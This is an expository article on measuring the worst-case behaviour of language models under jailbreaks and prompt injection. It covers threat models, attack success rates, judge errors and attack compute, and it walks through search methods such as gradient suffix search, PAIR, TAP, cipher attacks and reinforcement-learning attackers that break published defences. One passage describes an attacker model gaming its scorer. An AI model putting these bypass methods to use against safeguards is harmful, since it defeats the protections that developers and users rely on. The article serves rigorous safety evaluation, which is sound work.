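# The worst-case behaviour of large language models under adversarial inputs, and whether training data predicts it

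## What the worst case of a language model is

The *worst case of a large language model* is the worst response it gives to any input that a specified attacker could send. A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It divides an input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Companies that build chat assistants on such models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. The models usually refuse when users ask plainly, but other inputs can still get them to answer. An *adversarial input* is one that someone chose to make a model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. A *jailbreak* is an adversarial input that gets a safety-trained model to comply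 with a request it should refuse.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that this text contains enough examples of undesired behaviour for the model to acquire it. Fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller, chosen dataset, teaches the model to follow instructions. Safety training is fine-tuning that also aims to make the model harmless. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs and the training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that models trained this way may be harmless most of the time but not when someone is trying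 to break them.

### Three questions about bad answers

People who ask how badly a model can behave may want to know whether any input can produce a bad answer, how likely a bad answer is for a particular input, or how often bad answers occur over a stream of inputs. A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

All three treat the model as a rule that turns an input x into a probability distribution over answers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

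P(t₁…tₙ | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | x, t₁…tₙ₋₁)

Any single long answer is therefore improbable. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.00003. For safety the interesting quantity is the total probability of all the bad answers together. Let B(o) equal 1 if a *judge* (the person, classifier or rule that decides what counts as a failure) rejects the answer o, and 0 otherwise. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the *elicitation probability* of an input as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour:

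p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1], where o is one sampled answer to x

Researchers have found many inputs for which the probability that a model gives useful instructions is below 0.01 but above zero. Someone who resamples one of these inputs will nearly always get a refusal, but will sometimes get the instructions.

The existence question then reads: if A is the set of inputs the attacker may send,

is there an x in A with p(x) > ε?

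The threshold ε has to be there. A model turns its raw scores l into probabilities with the softmax function, which appears in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* in this form:

probability of token j = exp(lⱼ) / Σₖ exp(lₖ)

Softmax computes token probabilities from exponentials, which are never zero, so under plain sampling every possible text has some probability, including the worst text anyone could write. With a threshold of ε = 0, every model can therefore produce a bad output, and the question doesn't distinguish between models unless the sampling procedure cuts off improbable tokens or always takes the most probable one, which makes p(x) either 0 or 1. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) ask whether any bad response to a single prompt has a likelihood above a threshold. They lower the threshold as the response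 gets longer, because a fixed one would rule out all but very short answers. They also found that small changes in the sampling settings can drastically change a model's vulnerability, so an elicitation probability describes a model only under particular settings.

For a stream of inputs with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Jones and colleagues use the *aggregate risk*, the probability that at least one answer is bad:

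1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a model samples each answer independently, the probability that all its answers are acceptable is the product of the probabilities that each one is. A failure with a probability of one in a million per query therefore has about a 99.995% chance of happening at least once in ten million queries, since the probability that it never happens is 0.999999 to the power of ten million, or about 0.000045. The chance of seeing it in a thousand-query test before release is about 0.1%. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models answer billions a day, and they use results at the smaller scale to forecast failures at the larger one.

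Two models can have similar aggregate risks even when their worst inputs have very different elicitation probabilities. Suppose that, out of ten million inputs to the first model, one has an elicitation probability of 0.5 and the rest have zero. The aggregate risk is 50%. If the second model has the same total spread evenly, so that every input has a probability of one in twenty million, its aggregate risk is 39%. But an attacker who learns the first model's one bad input succeeds half the time, while no input to the second model works better than any other.

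There are theoretical reasons to expect that some prompts can make a language model behave badly even after safety training. Wolf and colleagues describe a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part with weight α and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes these weights, much as evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If each sentence typical of the bad part raises its log-odds by at least β on average, about ln(1/α)/β sentences are enough to give the two parts equal weight. With α at one in a million and β at 1, that is 14 sentences. They prove that for any α above zero, some prompt makes the model behave like its bad part. *Mission Impossible* (2024) contains another proof, under different assumptions, that jailbreaks remain after safety training. How far Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to a real model depends on whether safety training leaves a distinct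 bad part, and the theorem does not cover separate filters on inputs or outputs.

### What the attacker may do

The set A comes from a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources the attacker has. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a safety claim made without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For a chat assistant, the attacker may be the user, who can type anything but cannot alter the markers that the software puts around each turn. The attacker may also be an outsider who plants text in an e-mail that an honest user's assistant will read.

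In a *white-box attack* the attacker has access to the model's internals, while in a *black-box attack* the attacker sees only its answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises researchers for applying the same labels to different degrees of access. An *adaptive attack* is designed or adjusted for the defence under test, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use. Knowledge of the internals affects which bad inputs an attacker finds, but not which ones exist. A researcher who wants the worst case will therefore assume a very well-informed attacker, even if no such attacker is known. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that this is useful even when the concern is accident rather than malice, because a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, while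 a deliberate search may find the failure.

### Bounds from attacks and from proofs

A model's *robustness* is the share of harmful requests for which no permitted input draws a bad answer. A successful attack shows that a bad input exists for a request, and anyone can rerun the input to check. A failed attack doesn't show that there is no bad input, because the attack may have missed one. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the unwanted response within its budget, so robustness is at most 1 − ASR, as long as the judge is right. A lower bound requires a proof. A *certificate* is a proved limit that holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried.

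certified share ≤ robustness ≤ 1 − ASR

If an attack breaks 30 out of 100 requests and a certificate proves that 20 of the others are robust, the model's robustness is between 20% and 70%. Only a better attack or a better proof will narrow that range.

The upper bound on robustness can be very loose. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build test cases for GPT-2, a small early model, each with at least one input known to produce a chosen output. They then ran two leading automatic attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on these cases. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. When the attacks could alter ten times as many tokens, the figures rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. Judging by the first ARCA result, robustness would have been about 89%, but the true value was zero because every case had a known solution.

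A newer comparison has the same problem. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a strong white-box attack on three models with 50 harmful requests. Most defences without a random element fell to 0% robustness, while defences that randomly alter the input before the model reads it kept between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues expect the true robustness of the randomised defences to be low, because the attack could add 20 tokens, enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a safety detector. They think the randomness mostly hampers the search for a successful attack. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) puts the general point statistically: for tasks with a fixed set of outputs, the ASR is a consistent estimator of vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks. More test data makes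 that estimate more precise but gives no information about attacks outside the family.

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues explains that proofs of robustness for image classifiers generally cover only a specific list of examples and changes to them below a given size. The robustness that researchers could prove at the time was also orders of magnitude lower than the estimated robustness of the best unproved defences.

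### From images to text

Research on such inputs in deep neural networks began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a wrong label of their choice. For every network and every image they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, these changes fooled the classifier every time, while much heavier random noise, which left the digits barely readable to people, still left it right about half the time. Szegedy and colleagues described the misclassified images as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) traced the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks combine their inputs, and used a fast method of making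 such images to produce extra training data. The defences that followed mostly failed, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* presents attacks on seven of them. Theorists are still trying to explain why the weakness exists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is one recent attempt.

Text models resisted automatic attacks for longer than image models did, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but not a token. In June 2023 the best success rate that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues got with existing attacks on Vicuna, a safety-tuned open model, was 8%. They conjectured that better attacks would achieve with text what was already possible with images. A month later Zou and colleagues published an automatic search for a string of tokens that an attacker appends to a request, and it got Vicuna to produce 99 of 100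 harmful behaviours. The June attacks aimed for toxic words, whereas the July attack aimed for compliance with harmful requests. Strings optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones, in up to 84% of cases for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude. All these models are long out of date, but the weakness remains. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested, though experts were taking longer to find them for certain models. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

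For images, researchers had an agreed formula. The 2019 guide defines the worst-case loss of a classifier f as

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ], over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the penalty for a wrong label, and D the distance between the original image and the altered one (this ε is a limit on distance, not a probability). For open-ended text, hardly any of these symbols has a settled meaning, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. There is no single correct answer y. Harm has no formal definition, so the penalty L depends on a judge's opinion. A limit on distance makes no sense either, because a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the input was, so researchers usually let the attacker send anything. That allows trivial cases, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence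 the attacker has written. Even a narrow definition of harm can misclassify answers. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues counted an answer as toxic if it contained a word from a list, which included an answer in which Vicuna swore and then immediately said it was joking.

Some researchers argue that language models have an easier task than image classifiers, a view Rando and colleagues also discuss. On this view, a classifier must recognise guacamole and never label a cat as guacamole, while a language model only has to avoid explaining how to build a bomb, in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Their reply seems right for harm in general, but it is weaker when the failure is narrow and easy to check, such as revealing a particular password.

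### Predicting the worst case from training data

Everything so far requires somebody to attack the model or prove something about it. But a model's behaviour comes from its training, so one might hope to predict its weak points from the training data. The first question is whether a model fails more easily in a *domain* (the subject, language or format of a text) where its training data was thin or full of harmful material. The second is whether, and by how much, the worst case changes when a developer changes the *data composition*, meaning the kinds of text in the training set and their proportions.

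Predicting a jailbreak from training data requires more than explaining it afterwards. Once a jailbreak has worked, a researcher can usually find some feature of the data that explains it, and could probably have found a different feature if a different jailbreak had worked. To make a prediction, the researcher has to choose a quantity, such as the attack success rate (ASR) or the elicitation probability, fix the threat model, and commit to a figure or ranking based on the data before anyone attacks the model. The attack results can then show that the forecast was wrong. But the upper bound on robustness may be looser in one domain because the attacks there were weaker, so a forecast could look right or wrong because of the attacks rather than the model's robustness.

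Early results are mixed on whether training data predicts worst-case behaviour. Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large share of their adversarial images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. This shared weakness cannot come from particular training examples, though it may come from what the two datasets had in common or from how people build and train networks. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the parts of their mixture could correspond to the sources of the training text, which would tie bad behaviour directly to the composition of the data. But in their theory, a bad prompt exists whenever the bad part of the mixture has any weight above zero, and cutting that weight tenfold only adds about 2.3/β sentences to the prompt. If that is right, the composition of the data could predict how long an attack prompt must be but would be little help in predicting whether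 an attack is possible. Counting bad documents would not give the weight either, because fine-tuning changes it after pretraining.

It is also hard in practice to test whether training data predicts worst-case behaviour, because developers rarely publish exactly what they trained on. Rando and colleagues add that the same content recurs across a modern training set in many near-copies; a model may learn the plot of a novel from reviews and fan discussions without being trained on the book itself. Outsiders must therefore either train smaller models on data they control or work with coarse categories such as subject and language.

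## Deciding what counts as a failure and how much effort an attacker gets

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the test and the model. Before running any attack, an evaluator chooses the harmful requests, the judge, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the computing budget. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack under stated conditions succeeds, by a stated criterion, on a request drawn from a stated population. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and both tests estimate them well.

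### Harmful requests that are not harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 requests that an earlier group had written to match the usage policies of large AI providers. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests had succeeded without a jailbreak, and in some categories 80% or more had. Many of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activity, answering only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier group had reported jailbreak success above 80% in this category, which is weak evidence of danger if most of the answers broke no rule.

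The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a comparison in which the attack success rate changed depending on whether the judge counted any non-refusal as a success or only useful harmful help.

### How judge errors change the result

Tests produce too many answers for people to read, so evaluators grade them with either a classifier trained for the job or a general chat model given grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, caught 97% of the harmful answers (its *recall*), and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its *precision*). Three small chat models had a precision of 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.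 Gao did not tune their instructions, which may explain some of the misses.

A later audit found much larger errors. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) generated four million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to test a physics-inspired model of repeated attacks. IBM's safety model, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of them as jailbreaks, and the HarmBench judge flagged 0.3%. Biroli then audited 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, leaving out 37 unclear cases. Only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged and 88% of those both flagged.

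Suppose a judge flags 50 of 100 answers, each to a different request, giving an ASR of 50%. If the judge's precision is 14%, only 7 of the flagged answers are harmful, and if it is 79%, about 40 are. For judges that flag too much, Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the precision, but this correction ignores the harmful answers that the judge missed. In Biroli's audit, 3 of the 96 labelled answers that both judges had passed were harmful. Since the judges had passed 3.8 million answers, that rate implies about 119,000 missed cases, four times as many as the two judges caught between them. The true share of harmful answers would then be about 3.7%. Granite's raw figure of 4.4% is close to that by luck, while its precision-corrected figure of 0.6% is far too low. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 2% to 9%.

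*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for both kinds of error:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that the judge passes. Gao's figures imply a specificity of about 0.84 for the HarmBench classifier. If the classifier measures an ASR of 20%, the formula gives a true rate of about 5%, whereas multiplying by precision gives 17%. Precision falls when harmful answers are rarer, so a precision measured on one set of answers doesn't apply to a safer model.

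*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For Gao's weakest judge the denominator is about 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of nearly 20 points in the corrected rate. Reusing one set of human labels for several models also assumes that the judge errs in the same way on all of them.

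Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can make one of two equally safe models look much worse, even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, each model gives a harmful answer to half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the expected attack success rate (ASR) is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%.

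There is evidence that judges err unevenly. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. The answers came from four open models, and only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack. They would score higher on ordinary output, which includes many obvious refusals that the sample left out, but the attack success rate depends on the answers that a judge flags. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling, which counts as a success if any of up to N attempts works, looked like the strongest attack before the results were corrected for the judge's precision and the weakest afterwards.

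Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. On the 20 requests hardest to break in Biroli's experiment, Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers as harmful. At that error rate, a model that never gives a harmful answer would have an ASR of 76% after 100 attempts per request and 99.9% after 500.

### How many attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses ASR@N for the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt at a request has a 0.5 probability of success, the chance that the request counts after five attempts is 97% under the any-attempt rule and 3% under the all-attempts rule. The any-attempt rule suits the worst case, because an attacker usually needs only one success.

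Some published comparisons allow one attack more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on Llama 2, a model from 2023, in which a method that varies the sampling settings scored 89% using the best of 392 answers to each request, while the automatic suffix search of Zou and colleagues scored 31% using a single answer. A request with only a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

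Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high *temperature* (a sampling setting that makes improbable tokens more likely), and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another group had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, and the best reached 88%, although with a different judge. In a related experiment, the success rate of single answers stayed near 20% at most temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. Higher temperatures had raised many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when an attacker can try repeatedly.

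An attack therefore has to outperform the plain request when both get the same number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends this baseline and reports that the ranking of two attacks reversed when their budgets changed.

### Counting computation instead of queries

Equal numbers of attempts can hide very unequal effort. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, instead of queries. Running a model once costs about 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations, and computing gradients costs about twice as much again. They compared three attacks:

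- A template attack rewraps the request in a ready-made format at each step, and pays only for the model's answer and the judge.
- A rewriting attack, PAIR, also pays for a second language model that rephrases the request after each failure.
- A gradient attack, the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, needs the model's internals and tests 128 candidate suffixes at every step.

A *risk-compute curve* plots the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations used per request, as the attacker's step limit rises from one to ten. One summary of the curve is the computation needed to reach 50% success. Another is average efficiency, the risk gained per unit of computation, which also works when an attack never reaches 50%.

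Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this to four successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The base version has had only pretraining. Each later version adds one stage of training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose results a program can check. The table shows the computation needed to reach 50% success on HarmBench, in trillions of operations, with the ASR after ten steps in brackets.

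| Version | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| After SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| After DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| After RLVR | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

SFT sharply raised the effort needed for an attack, and the later stages of alignment training reversed part of that increase. The same pattern appeared on JailbreakBench, a second set of requests that partly overlaps with HarmBench. "Not reached" means only that ten steps were too few, and the suffix search in the Llama 2 comparison ran for 500. The attacks also needed little compute. A full gradient run over 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request.

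Between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate rose twentyfold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for the template attack. Most of the twentyfold rise comes from running a model about 15 times larger. The template figures also include a fixed amount of compute for a judge with 8 billion parameters. That amount far exceeds the compute needed to run the smaller model, so it lowers the ratio. The template attack still broke 94% of requests on the larger model within ten steps.

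The attacker's access can change which of two models appears more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The extra training lowered the ASR of the rewriting attack, which uses only the model's answers, from 98% to 75%, but raised the ASR of the gradient attack from 36% to 67%. They suggest that the training covered natural-language attacks but not the odd token strings that gradient searches find. Suffixes transferred from another open model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests against Qwen3-8B.

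The rewriting attack's figures are probably too high because the judge saw the rewritten request, not the original. In one published example, the request had drifted from pirating files to sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success.

### Which settings of an attack

Most attacks have settings, and published results often give only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) is the gap between the best and the average setting, relative to the best:

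VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of 0 means all settings work equally well, and a value near 1 means the best result is exceptional. *Union Coverage* is the share of requests on which at least one tested setting succeeds.

Maple and colleagues tested PAIR with three instruction templates and one to three rounds of rewriting, for nine settings. They also tested *bijection learning*, in which the attacker teaches the model a cipher through examples and sends the request in that cipher. They tried six degrees of scrambling and six different numbers of examples, for 36 settings. Each test used the same 100 HarmBench requests and the HarmBench judge.

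| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Union Coverage is the more useful measure of the worst case, since a real attacker can try several settings. Llama-3.1-8B looks fairly robust at 17% and much less so at 43%. But trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts, and Maple and colleagues did not run the best setting 36 times for comparison, so some of the extra coverage may come from resampling. Some may also come from judge errors, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers would by itself produce a Union Coverage of about 30% over 36 attempts.

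The VSM depends heavily on which settings the evaluator includes. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 bijection settings never worked, and leaving them out would lower the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59. On all three models, the best setting left every letter unchanged, so the request was not in cipher. Testing the plain requests would have shown how much the attack added.

### What a report must state before a comparison

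Chouldechova and colleagues liken a careless comparison of ASRs to setting a two-year survival rate for one treatment against a three-year rate for another. To rule that out, the report on each model has to state:

- the harmful requests, and why answering each of them would be harmful;
- the criterion for success, any score threshold, and the judge's error rates on human-labelled answers from that model under that attack;
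- the attacker's access, and the model's system prompt and sampling settings;
- the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, the stopping rule, calls to other models and the total computation, preferably with ASRs at several budgets;
- every attack setting tried, with its ASR and the Union Coverage;
- the result for unmodified requests under the same budget.

Even if two reports match on these points, their ASRs can differ by chance. If each model is tested on a separate random sample of 100 requests and both ASRs are near 50%, the gap must be about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

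## Searching for the inputs that produce the worst responses

No evaluator can try every input. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a suffix of only 20 tokens can take about 10¹⁰² forms. An attack therefore has to search: it tries some inputs, measures how close each came to a bad answer, and uses the results to choose what to try next. That takes an objective for scoring candidates, a set of permitted inputs and a rule for proposing the next candidate. Chen and colleagues write the problem as

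minimise L(f(x′)) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ d

Here x is the original request, x′ is the attacker's version of it, and f is the whole system under attack, including any filters. The loss L is low when the answer is close to what the attacker wants. The limit d on the distance D might allow 20 added tokens.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly all attacks on language models as a loop of four steps: propose candidate inputs, score them, select the best, and update the method for proposing the next ones. An algorithm, a second language model or a person can propose the inputs.

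The objective is nearly always a substitute for the thing the evaluator cares about, because harm has no formula. Token-by-token searches usually pick a target text t, such as an agreeable opening sentence, and minimise

L(x′) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x′, t₁…tᵢ₋₁)

A low loss means the model is likely to begin its answer with t, but it may still refuse in the next sentence or write nonsense. The search will also miss inputs that produce a harmful answer with a different opening.

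### Token-by-token search

The suffix search of Zou and colleagues uses gradients, which estimate how a small change in each part of the input would affect the loss. At each step it uses them to shortlist replacement tokens, tests a batch of replacements, and keeps the best. In its standard form it takes 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations for one suffix of 20 tokens. Versions without gradients change one position at a time and keep any change that lowers the loss, so they need only the probabilities of the target tokens, not the model's internals.

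Gradients help less with text than with images, because replacing a token is never a small change. When Chen and colleagues added gradients to their search, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 88.0% to 42.7%. The three runs with gradients gave 42%, 82% and 4%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. They used a gradient attack against only 1 of the 12 defences they tested, and it reached an ASR of 96%.

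These searches find strings of odd tokens that nobody would think to type, but they can miss a simple sentence that would work. *Claudini* (2026) describes a test in which a suffix of 15 tokens had to make a model output ten random tokens. Telling the model to repeat the ten tokens is a known solution. Of the AI agents that designed search algorithms for this test, only GPT-5.5 found it.

*Claudini* shows how much a result can depend on the search algorithm. It gave an AI agent 33 published algorithms and had it write, test and revise new ones without human help. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests about weapons of mass destruction that the agent had not seen, the best published algorithm got the model to pass 47.5% as safe. Algorithms from two separate agent runs reached 75% and 80% with the same amount of computation.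 The upper bound on the model's robustness therefore fell from about 53% to 20%, although the model had not changed. Most of the gain came from combining parts of known algorithms and tuning their settings, so ideas already published could have tightened the earlier bound considerably.

### How a weak test flatters a defence

Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of a search matters. They attacked Llama-3-8B, protected by a filter that rejects improbable text, using 50 harmful requests, three runs and at most 100 steps.

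| Version of the search | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| Full version | 88.0% |
| Optimises against the model alone, without the filter | 8.0% |
| Does not keep token boundaries the same in the search and the final test | 9.3% |
| Starts every request from the same suffix, not from the last one found | 36.0% |
| Uses gradients to choose candidates | 42.7% |

An evaluator who ran the search against the model alone could have reported 92% robustness for a system that the full search broke 88% of the time, and 99.3% of the time with 500 steps. The token-boundary result is worse, in a way, because it comes from a programming detail. Adding a space between a request and a suffix can change how the software divides the text into tokens, so that the model receives a different input from the one the search optimised.

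The same thing happened with other deterministic defences, meaning those without a random element. Chen and colleagues tested the filter, examples of refusals in the prompt, a reminder to behave responsibly, and a defensive text tuned against attacks, each on three models. The defended models refused 70% to 100% of the time when the suffixes had been optimised against the undefended versions. When the search ran through the defence, refusals fell to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 2% in the other. Their judge counts only stock phrases as refusals, so some of the other answers may have been useless rather than harmful.

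The randomised defences kept their 62% to 88% robustness under the same search. Two of them change or mask each token with a probability of 25%, then use another model to repair the text. A 20-token suffix passes through the first stage unchanged only 0.3% of the time. This makes it hard to tell good candidates from bad ones, because the same suffix gets a different score on every try and a better suffix can score worse than the one it would replace. Averaging each score over 100 tries would cut the noise tenfold, but every step would then take 100 times as much computation.

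A search can therefore stall even when many successful inputs exist, as Chen and colleagues suspect happened here. A readable suffix might survive the random changes, since a sentence can keep its meaning after losing a few words. Their example is a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain the danger. That suffix might well get past a safety detector, but the model's answer would then be harmless. The argument is more convincing for the detector than for the whole system, and a certificate would be needed to settle the question.

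### Attacker language models

An attacker who sees only the target's replies can use a second language model to propose prompts. PAIR, the rewriting attack described above, revises a prompt after each refusal. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) develops several versions at once and drops the ones that score badly. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) reframes the request once, using a persuasion technique, without feedback. These attacks find readable prompts that change the request's context or purpose, and are unlikely to find the odd strings that token searches produce.

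In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open models with about 30 billion parameters and no safety training left. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that it was.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
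|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Fixed templates alone, at about 47,000 attempts per model, would have made Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look almost unbreakable. The tree search succeeded on far more requests, and more than half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first of three steps. Franco concludes that deeper search brings diminishing returns, but three steps are too few to show what a long search would find. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacker model than the other two did, so its higher rates may partly reflect a better attacker.

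An attacker model also needs a scorer to guide it, and the search may satisfy the scorer instead of the real objective. When PAIR attacked Opus 4.8, Franco's judges upheld only 15.5% of the successes the scorer had flagged. The judges didn't review the attempts the scorer hadn't flagged, so the rates in the table are lower bounds on the attacks' success rates.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also changes the attacker model itself. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacker makes five attempts at a task in each of 32 separate sessions, and receives the target's output and a score after each attempt. Training then makes the choices from the better sessions more likely. The method can work with the target's outputs alone, but in these experiments the scores also used its token probabilities.

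An attacker's progress can be sudden. Against Data Sentinel, a defence that hides a test inside the prompt, the attacker failed almost completely at first. Midway through training, it found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that defeated the defence. An evaluator whose budget ran out before then would have reported that the system was robust.

The attacker may also learn to exploit the scoring. Against another defence, StruQ, it learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo the phrase. This earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand. What an attacker learns from one model may also fail to transfer to others. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) reports that extra training against Llama2-7B raised an attacker's success on that model by 3.8% and lowered it on Llama3-8B by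 4.3%. An attacker's poor result against a model it wasn't trained on is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* mainly tests 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have ASRs near zero. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that a user's assistant will read. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it, and gave it a large budget. Their methods included reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the best attempts so far.

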